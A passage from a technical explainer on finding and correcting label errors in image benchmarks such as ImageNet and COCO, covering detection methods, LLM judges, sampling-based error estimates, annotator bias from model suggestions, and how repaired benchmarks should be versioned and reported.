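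A simpler rule that flags every image whose top prediction differs from its label would have flagged image 6. The thresholds prevent this because a probability of 0.50 is low for a tiger. They also adjust for models that are overconfident about particular classes.

### What the suspects turn out to be

In the 2021 survey, an average of 51% of the flagged items that people checked were mislabelled, across image, text and sound datasets. For the six image datasets alone, the average was about 35%, ranging from 15% on MNIST to 75% on QuickDraw. The false alarms include a cropped part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from an aircraft's cockpit, both unusual images for their class.

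The method also misses errors. In the survey's expert review of ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because unflagged images make up 89% of the set, they contain most of the errors.

Many of these errors go unnoticed because the model makes the same mistake as the labellers. Suppose the model in the example had learned from its training labels to classify tigers like the one in image 4 as tiger cats. It might then give that image a probability of 0.85 for "tiger cat" and 0.10 for "tiger". The threshold for "tiger cat" would rise to 0.825, image 4 would be counted as correctly labelled, and the estimated error rate would fall to zero.

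Cross-validation doesn't prevent this. It stops a model from memorising the label of image 4, but the model still learns the same kind of mistake from the other parts of the data. EVA-02 repeats an estimated 61% of one large group of wrong labels in ImageNet, so an audit that checked only the images where EVA-02 disagrees with the label could find at most 39% of that group.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the image's true class. If that holds and the model's probabilities aren't too far off, it provably finds every error. Real errors also depend on the image itself, since a labeller is more likely to confuse two animals in poor light. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

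Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many ways of using a model's predictions to find wrong labels. They tested them on images and tabular data, with both artificial and real errors. No method was best everywhere. The most consistent one averages the model's probabilities over every pass through the training data, then measures how much more probable the top alternative class is than the given label. It doesn't need cross-validation, because a network tends to learn the general pattern before it memorises individual wrong labels, so its early predictions still contradict them. For most methods other than confident learning, predictions from this single training run worked better than those from cross-validation.

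In these tests each method flagged as many images as there were errors. An auditor doesn't know that number in advance and has to decide when to stop checking.

### Looking at an image's neighbours

SelfClean tries to avoid learning the labellers' mistakes by training its network without labels. The network learns to give similar embeddings to different crops and colourings of the same picture. SelfClean then compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with the same label, s, and with any other label, d:

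score = d²/(s² + d²)

A low score is suspicious. If a "tiger cat" image lies 0.30 from the nearest other tiger cat but 0.10 from a tiger, its score is 0.01/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1. If the distances were reversed, the score would be 0.9.

This can still miss errors that occur in groups. If twenty tigers are labelled "tiger cat", each one's nearest neighbour may be another mislabelled tiger, so its score looks normal. DataEval's version averages over up to 50 neighbours, which makes it less dependent on a single image but less suited to small classes. With 50 images per class, it compares an image with all 49 others in its class and with the 49 most similar of nearly 50,000 images from other classes. Many correctly labelled images in a varied class could fail that comparison.

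Gröger and colleagues also tested SelfClean on known errors in real datasets. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, its ranking had an average precision of 47.8%, compared with 30.7% for the best rival. On ImageNet, SelfClean scored 8.4% and the best rival 4.3%. The ImageNet result probably understates SelfClean's performance, because the known errors came from images that confident learning had flagged, so any other real error that SelfClean ranked highly counted as a false alarm. But SelfClean's automatic mode, which sets its own cut-off, estimated that less than 1% of ImageNet labels were wrong, whereas relabelling the validation set found errors in about 12%.

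A newer method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class in a trained network's internal features and flags images that match another class better. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues report in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) that it found many more errors in medical image datasets than established methods did, at the same precision. In one case, further training on the corrected data reduced a model's test errors by 33.8%. Because the network learned from the original labels, systematic errors in them could mislead this method, as they do confident learning.

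### Missing and misplaced boxes

In a detection benchmark, the auditor can run a detector and look at the boxes that match no label. Each is either a false alarm or an object that the annotators missed. Penquitt and colleagues used their relabelling of four benchmarks to compare ways of sorting these cases:

- Confidence ranking puts the unmatched boxes in order of the detector's own confidence.
- Loss inspection looks for places where the detector's training penalty is high, meaning that its output and the label disagree strongly.
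- ObjectLab and MetaDetect calculate more elaborate scores from the predictions and the labels.

The table shows the average precision of each ranking:

| Method | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranking | 23.4% | 38.2% | 59.7% | 36.7% |
| MetaDetect | 18.7% | 26.4% | 19.9% | 21.2% |
| ObjectLab | 18.4% | 21.0% | 30.0% | 14.7% |
| Loss inspection | 15.5% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

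The simplest method was best on all four benchmarks. Most of the errors are missing boxes, and a confident detection where there is no label directly indicates a missing box. Wrong classes, which the other methods also look for, account for only about 1% of the errors on COCO. Loss inspection may have been at a disadvantage because it had to use a different detector. The 59.7% on KITTI is inflated, because most of the "missing" objects there are in regions that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled.

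Even the best method requires a lot of checking. At its best cut-off on COCO, 38% of the flagged boxes were real errors, and these made up 51% of all errors. By these figures, a reviewer would have to check about 33,000 boxes, nearly as many as the 36,781 in COCO's original labels, to find some 12,000 errors. Checking every unmatched box would find 98% of the errors, but only one box in 50 would be a real error. A reviewer with less time can start at the top of the list and stop early.

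### Why artificial errors were a poor test

Earlier studies had reported much better results for such methods, mostly on errors the researchers had introduced themselves. Real errors are hard to test on because someone has to find them all first.

Deleting boxes at random leaves many large, obvious objects unlabeled, and any good detector will find them. Human annotators mostly miss small, half-hidden or crowded objects, and detectors miss those too. Randomly switched class labels are also easy to find. If tigers are relabeled as tiger cats at random, a model can't learn from the pictures which ones were changed, so it keeps predicting "tiger", which disagrees with the wrong labels. In 2019, Northcutt and his co-authors tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 labels that they had switched with fixed probabilities for each pair of classes, as the method's theory assumes.

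Artificial errors can still be useful for training. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) presents a network that learned from deliberately damaged labels and then found real errors in Cityscapes, Pascal VOC, COCO and two other datasets. For most of these datasets, the researchers counted how many of the network's suggestions were correct, which measures its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

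### Multimodal models as judges

An auditor can also show the image and its label to a multimodal language model and ask whether the label is right. In November 2026, Guo tested two such models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The table compares their answers with human labels. Precision is the share of rejected labels that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that they rejected.

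| Images | Number | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation, kept by failure screens | 486 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet validation, random | 292 | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 301 | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 143 | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 140 | 10% | – | 0.07 |

On ImageNet-A, the judges found one of 14 wrong labels.

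The judges had higher precision on the screened images only because half of those images had wrong labels to find. They rejected about 11% of the correct labels in that group, compared with about 3% in the random group. An auditor who tests a judge on suspicious images and then uses it on a whole benchmark should therefore expect a larger share of its rejections to be false alarms. Guo had required a precision of at least 0.80 and a recall of at least 0.50 beforehand, and the judges met both on the screened images but neither on the random ones.

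Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. On the same random images, ReaL, an earlier human relabelling, had a precision of only 0.36 and a recall of 0.56 when scored against ReImageNet. The judges raised fewer false alarms than ReaL but also found fewer errors.

It is tempting to correct for a judge's known weaknesses. If the judge rejects a share r of all labels, with recall c and a false-alarm rate f on correct labels, then:

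estimated error rate = (r − f)/(c − f)

The judges rejected 4.0% of a larger sample from ImageNet-A. Correcting this figure with the recall and false-alarm rate from random ImageNet images gives an estimated error rate of (4.0 − 2.7)/(47 − 2.7), or about 3%. The rates from screened images give an estimate below zero. The human annotator found an error rate of 10%. The correction fails because it assumes that the judges miss the same share of errors on both sets of images, but their recall was 0.47 on one and 0.07 on the other.

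### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

None of these lists of flagged images gives an unbiased error rate. The errors that people confirm among the flagged images give only a minimum, because the number of errors among the other images is unknown. To estimate the rate without bias, an auditor has to draw images at random from the whole benchmark, flagged or not, and have people check them.

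If n images show an error rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives the sample size for a chosen margin E:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E²

Suppose the auditor expects about 12% wrong labels and wants a margin of ±2 percentage points. Then n = 3.84 × 0.12 × 0.88/0.02², or about 1,014 images. At 67 seconds per image, the experts' pace in the 2021 survey, one person needs about 19 hours. An auditor with no idea of the error rate should assume 50%, which requires 2,401 images. Halving the margin quadruples the number of images needed.

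If 118 of 1,000 sampled images turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 11.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.8% to 13.8%. If the sample contains no errors, as can happen with a very clean benchmark, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 images.

A sample of this size includes only about one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it provides little information about any individual class. To measure each class to within 10 points, the auditor would have to check roughly 23 of its 50 images, or 23,000 in total.

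Lists of suspects can still help if the auditor samples from both the flagged and the unflagged images and weights the results by the size of each group. With the experts' figures for ImageNet, this gives:

0.109 × 41.4% + 0.891 × 16.0% ≈ 18.8%

That rate, like the survey's own estimate of close to 20%, includes incomplete labels.

### Adaptive auditing with ATLAS

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. In practice, auditors look at the results as they come in and stop when the interval seems narrow enough, so it contains the true error rate less than 95% of the time. They also want to check more images from classes with many doubtful labels, but an unweighted average would then overstate the error rate of the whole dataset.

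ATLAS solves both problems. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed it for wildlife records that determine conservation payments, then tested it on image benchmarks as well. It works as follows:

1. Group the images by given label, and by other information such as the camera if it is available.
2. Use the checks so far to predict the error rate in each group.
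3. Choose a group at random, favouring large groups and those with predicted error rates near 50%. Every group keeps some chance of selection. Then check a random image from it.
4. Correct the overall estimate, giving the result more weight if the image had a small chance of selection.
5. Update the interval, and stop once it is narrow enough.

Suppose 1,000 images consist of 900 in easy classes, with a predicted error rate of 5%, and 100 in hard classes, with a predicted rate of 50%. The predicted overall rate is (45 + 50)/1,000 = 9.5%. ATLAS weights each group by its size times √(p(1 − p)), which here is 196 for the easy classes and 50 for the hard ones. The hard classes therefore get about 20% of the checks, although they contain only 10% of the images. (This leaves out the small share that ATLAS distributes in proportion to group size.)

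After each check, the new estimate is:

Z = predicted rate + (group size/(total × chance of choosing the group)) × (result − predicted group rate)

The result is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. If the label from the hard group is wrong, Z = 0.095 + (100/(1,000 × 0.203)) × 0.5, or about 34%. If it is correct, Z is about −15%. A single value is almost meaningless, but the values average out to the true rate even when the predictions are wrong. If 70% of the hard labels are wrong instead of the predicted 50%, the true overall rate is 11.5%. The expected value of Z is also 11.5%, because it adds one tenth of the 20-point prediction error to 9.5%.

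To turn these values into an interval, ATLAS tests every possible error rate with two hypothetical bets. One gains when Z is higher than the candidate rate, and the other gains when Z is lower. If the candidate is the true rate, both bets are fair, so neither is likely ever to grow much. ATLAS rules out a rate once either bet reaches about 44 times its starting stake. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever reaching that level, so the chance of wrongly excluding the true rate is at most 4.5%. This limit holds over the entire audit, so the auditor may stop at any point.

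Lin and colleagues simulated audits of labels that already had corrected versions. This table shows how many checks each method typically needed for a margin of error of ±2 points at 95.5% confidence. CIFAR-10N consists of CIFAR-10 images with labels from crowd workers.

| Method | Can stop at any time | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | yes | 790 | 1,394 |
| ATLAS with images chosen at random | yes | 980 | 1,539 |
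| Prior–posterior-ratio method | yes | 4,035 | 2,216 |
| Ordinary formula | no | 1,434 | 748 |
| Serfling's inequality | no | 4,332 | 4,112 |

Serfling's inequality guarantees the margin of error for any set of labels, while the ordinary formula relies on an approximation and, in this test, on knowing the true variability.

ATLAS needed far fewer checks than the ordinary formula on CIFAR-10N but nearly twice as many on ReImageNet. Someone who only wants ImageNet's overall error rate and can commit to a sample size will do better with a simple random sample. Choosing groups adaptively saved only 9% on ReImageNet, probably because 1,394 checks spread over 1,000 classes reveal little about any one of them. The method saves more when groups differ widely. The choice of images also matters more for other quantities it can estimate, such as the share of correct labels in the three worst classes.

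All these calculations treat the expert's answers as correct. In a test on images whose true labels were known, Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. An auditor with the same error rates would estimate that about 8.6% of labels were wrong in a benchmark where the true figure was 12%. Checking more images would narrow the interval around 8.6% but would not correct the underestimate.

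## Repairing a benchmark and reporting the result

When an audit finds a tiger labelled as a tiger cat, the maintainer can replace the label. The image stays in the test and still has one right answer. But replacing the label doesn't help when an image shows several objects. Changing the label on a cluttered desk photo from "computer mouse" to "printer" would only swap one arbitrary choice for another.

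ReaL and ReImageNet accept several labels for such pictures. Volkov and colleagues warn that accuracy on their labels is therefore not directly comparable with a decade of single-label results. They offer three ways to test models with one right answer: using images with a single label, crops with a single object, or "dominant" objects, which annotators marked because a person notices them immediately. If all the dominant objects in a multi-label image belong to one class, only that class counts as correct. Gemma 4 scores 82.0% under this rule and EVA-02 74.3%, the reverse of their usual order. But only 323 images qualify, so each score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points.

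A maintainer can also keep the annotators' votes as a distribution, as Penquitt and colleagues did for four detection benchmarks. An evaluator can then compare the votes with the model's own probabilities, for example by their total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |model's probability − annotators' share|, over all classes

If 9 of 11 annotators chose "van" and 2 chose "car", and a model gives "van" 60% and "car" 40%, the distance between the votes and the model's prediction is ½ × (0.22 + 0.22) = 0.22. On COCO, the average distance for correctly placed boxes was 0.25 for Faster R-CNN and 0.38 for Grounding DINO, although Grounding DINO has the higher average precision. Part of the difference may be technical, because Faster R-CNN outputs a probability for "no object" and the researchers had to construct one for the other detectors. Collecting eleven votes took about 17 to 21 seconds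 of work per object. The votes show that people disagree, but not whether the cause is a blurred picture, an unclear class or a careless annotator.

Removal is the natural repair for an image that shows none of the classes. It is also the easiest repair to misuse.

### Removing only a model's apparent mistakes

Suppose a test has 1,000 images, 100 of them with wrong labels. Models A and B each recognise 80% of the 900 correctly labelled images and repeat 30 of the wrong labels, so both score 75%. Their mistakes are unrelated. A reviewer now looks only at the images that A got "wrong" and removes those with bad labels:

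| Images removed | Images left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| All 100 with wrong labels | 900 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| The 70 wrong labels that A contradicted | 930 | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| Those 70, and 60 debatable images that A missed | 870 | 86.2% | 78.3% |

A keeps credit for the 30 wrong labels it repeated, while B loses credit for some of the wrong labels it repeated. The last row is worse because a reviewer who drops debatable images only from A's mistakes removes hard images that A got wrong and keeps those it got right. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gap between A and B would usually be smaller, but both scores could then be too high.

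*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text benchmark, acknowledges a related circularity. Its makers used disagreements between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the old annotations to choose items for relabelling, then tested Claude on the relabelled benchmark. This selection can also lower Claude's score, because some of the chosen items will be ones it got wrong. The primary annotators didn't see Claude's answers, so the answers couldn't bias their labels, but they still affected which items were relabelled.

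A maintainer who can't review every image should review the images that models got wrong and a known fraction of those they got right, and apply the same removal rule to both groups.

### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

ReImageNet is the most thoroughly documented attempt to repair a whole test set. Volkov and colleagues recruited seven annotators aged 16 to 50. None had professional expertise in the subjects of the images, though some were dog or car enthusiasts. One lead annotator stayed throughout. New annotators practised on classes chosen for their difficulty, and those whose work fell short got feedback and more practice before they started on real images.

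Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the researchers divided them into 97 groups of related classes, starting from WordNet's hierarchy and revising it by hand. The median group had seven classes and the largest, birds, had 59. An annotator who works on all the terriers together is more likely to notice when an image of one breed is labeled as another.

Before labelling a group, the annotator studied its images, consulted sources such as the nature site iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition of each class. This reverses the original procedure, in which workers received a definition and checked images against it. The annotator then labelled the images one by one. For each image, a detector proposed up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP listed its 20 most likely classes with example pictures. The annotator could ignore both sets of suggestions, mark an object as "not sure", or state that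 the image showed no ImageNet class.

The researchers had expected to settle the rules in advance, using their own earlier analysis of ImageNet's flaws, but the annotators kept finding cases the rules didn't cover. It was unclear, for example, whether a toy gun counted as a gun or a face in a mirror as a face. The team added marks for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects a viewer can identify only by reading text. They also gave the same images to several annotators, usually without telling them, to find annotators who needed help and rules that needed changing.

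Volkov and colleagues conclude that one pass cannot be enough at this scale, because annotators discover many of the problems only by annotating. The argument is sound for changing rules, since someone who labelled images before the rule on reflections existed could not have followed it. The team therefore began a second pass under the final rules and had not finished it when they published in August 2026. They expect only minor changes.

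A second pass doesn't remove every error. All the annotators use the same table of definitions, so a wrong definition affects every image of that class, and rechecking the labels against it will confirm the mistake.

### Whether model suggestions steer the annotators

The main objection to this procedure is that annotators may lean towards the answers they are shown, which would favour the models that supplied them. Volkov and colleagues concede that suggestions may nudge annotators, and they warn against benchmarks annotated by the models under test. Yet for the second pass they replaced OpenCLIP's suggestions with those of multimodal language models that Kisel and colleagues had tested on the group's earlier labels.

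Penquitt and colleagues measured how strongly a suggestion affects people. In their normal task, annotators saw a box together with a proposed class. For comparison, 11 annotators labelled 1,000 objects from each dataset (for COCO, from each broad category) with no proposal. This table shows the average share of votes for the proposed class:

| Objects | No proposal shown | Proposal shown | After correction |
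|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The proposal added 16.8 points of bias for kitchen objects, which the correction reduced to 7.2. On Pascal VOC the bias fell from 7.0 points to 3.2, and KITTI showed no bias towards the proposal. The proposal seems to matter most where objects are easily confused.

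For kitchen objects, the correction multiplies the votes for the proposed class by 0.3 and rescales the total to 100%. If 10 of 11 people accepted "fork", its share falls from 91% to 75%. If all 11 accepted it, the share stays at 100%, so the method can't correct cases in which the proposed class misled everyone. The corrected figures may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because they include the objects the researchers used to tune it.

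The proposals in this experiment came from other annotators, who had marked the objects earlier, so the experiment measures deference to suggestions in general, not specifically to a model's. Answers took roughly twice as long without proposals, which explains why projects keep using them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the objection more directly, though with text. They had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community discussions, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions significantly changed which labels people chose, and the models' measured performance rose significantly when the assisted labels were used as the answer key. The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save time. Choosing a theme is more subjective than naming an animal, so suggestions probably affect labels for clear photographs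 less.

Two further studies suggest that letting people edit a suggestion doesn't fully protect them from its influence. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators of ambiguous videos accepted only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged, but they mostly moved the boundaries of the others and never deleted a segment. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people missed more errors when they had to supply a correction for every label they rejected. ReImageNet's second pass also makes accepting a suggestion easier than replacing it, because an annotator can accept a suggested box with a click but has to draw a new one by hand.

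Kisel and colleagues' recheck of the labels they had replaced is the image study closest to the disputed case. Annotators saw four proposals without their sources, one of which was GPT-4o's answer. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the first-pass labels, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs in 52.6% of the single-label images and 49.5% of the multi-label ones. They kept at least part of their own labels and added nothing from GPT-4o in 30.9% and 47.5% respectively, so they did not simply accept its proposals.

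GPT-4o's accuracy on the revisited images rose from about 34% to 55% with the revised labels. Those images make up 9.5% of the 31,250, so the revision would add about two points to its overall score. Some of that gain must come from fixing real errors, since the first pass contained clear mistakes. But no comparison group revisited the images without seeing GPT-4o's answer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from showing it to annotators. Hiding the source keeps them from trusting a famous model, but they may still prefer an answer that is already on the screen.

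A maintainer could measure this effect with little extra labeling by having one group label a random 2,000 images with suggestions and another group label the same images without them, then scoring the suggesting model against both sets of labels. If the choice of labels changed whether the model's prediction counted as correct on 100 of the images, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about one percentage point. Scoring a model that supplied no suggestions against both sets would show how much of any gain is specific to the suggesting model.

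### Scoring images that have no right answer

Even with identical labels, two groups can report different scores. Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct on the 4.3% of their images that show no ImageNet class, while Volkov and colleagues exclude such images. If n is the share of these images and a is the accuracy on the rest, the first rule gives:

score = (1 − n) × a + n

A model that gets 85% of the other images right scores 0.957 × 85% + 4.3% = 85.6% under the first rule and 85% under the second. The first rule adds n × (1 − a) to the score, where n is the share of images affected and a is the accuracy on the rest, so weaker models gain more. Excluding these images from Kisel and colleagues' results would lower PaliGemma 2's accuracy from 47.9% to 45.6%, but EVA-02's only from 90.0% to 89.6%.

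Exclusion is the better rule for accuracy because it gives no credit for arbitrary answers. But it also changes the set of images, so a fair comparison with an old score requires recomputing that score on the images that remain. EVA-02 scores 90.73% with the original labels on all 50,000 images and 91.38% with ReImageNet's labels on the remaining 48,114, an apparent gain of 0.65 points. With the original labels, it already scores 91.33% on those 48,114 images, so changing the labels contributed only 0.05 points. For GPT-5.4, the apparent gain is 6.3 points and the gain on the same images is 5.1.

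According to the same numbers, EVA-02 gives the original label on about three quarters of the excluded images, and GPT-5.4 does so on about 40%.

A model gets no credit under either rule for recognising that no class fits. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave a name outside the list for 16.4% of these images, compared with 5.3% of all images. Some of those names may have accurately described something ImageNet has no class for. Evaluators who care about this ability should test it separately.

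### Versions, manifests and changelogs

The maintainer should replace a damaged file with a fresh copy from the source and verify it against a checksum. Opening the damaged file and saving it again may stop the error message, but it doesn't restore the missing part of the picture, and it changes the checksum. If no good copy exists, the maintainer should take the image off the list and publish its name, so that everyone leaves out the same image.

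Every repair then needs a record. A manifest for a repaired version of ImageNet might contain rows like these:

| File | Checksum | 2012 label | Accepted labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 | 9f3a… | tiger cat | tiger | replaced in version 2 |
| image 2 | 41c7… | computer mouse | computer mouse, printer, desk | added to in version 2 |
| image 3 | d08e… | breakwater | none | excluded from version 2 |

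Because the old label stays in the file, anyone can calculate both scores from one set of predictions.

TensorFlow's changelog for ImageNet shows how useful even a short record is. A reader can tell that the label fix in release 2.0.0 could change a score, while 2.0.1, an encoding fix with "no changes from user point of view", should not. But the changelog doesn't identify the images that changed, which a list of filenames would have done. And if the first digit of the version number changed whenever any score could change, people wouldn't have to read the whole history.

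Versioning matters more for a benchmark whose makers expect it to keep changing. Volkov and colleagues invite corrections to their published labels. This should improve the labels, but two papers that both report "ReImageNet accuracy" could have used different ones. Frozen, dated releases would allow corrections to continue while keeping the labels fixed within a comparison.

After any repair to a benchmark, older results are no longer comparable with new ones. No formula can convert the old scores, because ReImageNet's labels raise some models' scores by 6 points and others' by almost nothing, so someone has to score the old models again. If their makers saved the prediction for every image, this takes minutes and requires no access to the model. Without saved predictions, it may be impossible for a commercial model that its owner has changed or withdrawn. Replacing images, as ciFAIR did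 for CIFAR's duplicates, takes more work because every model has to run again.

This is a reason to publish scores on both the old and new labels for a few years, and to save the models' predictions. It doesn't justify keeping only the old labels, because a long series of comparable scores is of little use if the latest differences come partly from models repeating errors in the labels.

### What a report should contain

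A reader needs enough detail to tell whether two scores are comparable. This form has invented results for two models:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | ImageNet-1k validation set, manifest version 2, with its checksum |
| Corrected labels | ReImageNet, with release date; any listed label counts |
| Images scored | 48,114 of 50,000; 1,886 without a valid class excluded; none unreadable |
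| Preprocessing | decoder and resizing filter with library versions; input size; crop |
| Class names or prompt | exact text, and how replies outside the list count |
| Score on original labels, same images | A 86.9%, B 86.7% |
| Score on corrected labels | A 88.1%, B 88.9% |
| B's lead, original labels | −0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.1) |
| B's lead, corrected labels | 0.8 points (95% interval 0.5 to 1.2) |
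| Role in the labelling | whether A, B or a related model suggested labels |

The interval for the lead comes from the images that only one of the models gets right. If B alone is right on b images, A alone on c, and the test has N images, then:

lead = (b − c)/N

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N

With b = 3,900, c = 3,500 and N = 48,114, the lead is 0.83 points and the margin is 0.35. The interval does not account for errors in the corrected labels. Where two relabellings exist, reporting results on both gives readers some idea of how much those errors matter, as Guo does with ReaL and ReImageNet.

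### Adoption by late 2026

Corrected labels for the whole ImageNet validation set have been available since ReaL was released in 2020, but they haven't replaced the originals. In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues wrote that most researchers still use the 2012 labels, based on their impression of the field rather than a count. Three months later, Guo was still asking developers to report accuracy on corrected labels alongside accuracy on the original ones, and asking maintainers of benchmarks built from model failures to publish corrected answers.

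The standard tools make the old labels easier to use. TensorFlow's main ImageNet entry gives each image a single integer label and has no field for alternatives. ReImageNet's labels are free to use, but Guo describes the release as gated, so an evaluation script can't simply download them as it does the rest of the benchmark.

Some benchmarks have adopted corrections in part. ImageNet-Hard accepts ReaL's classes in addition to the original label, but the original label is still the only accepted answer for 93% of the images that Guo traced back to ImageNet.
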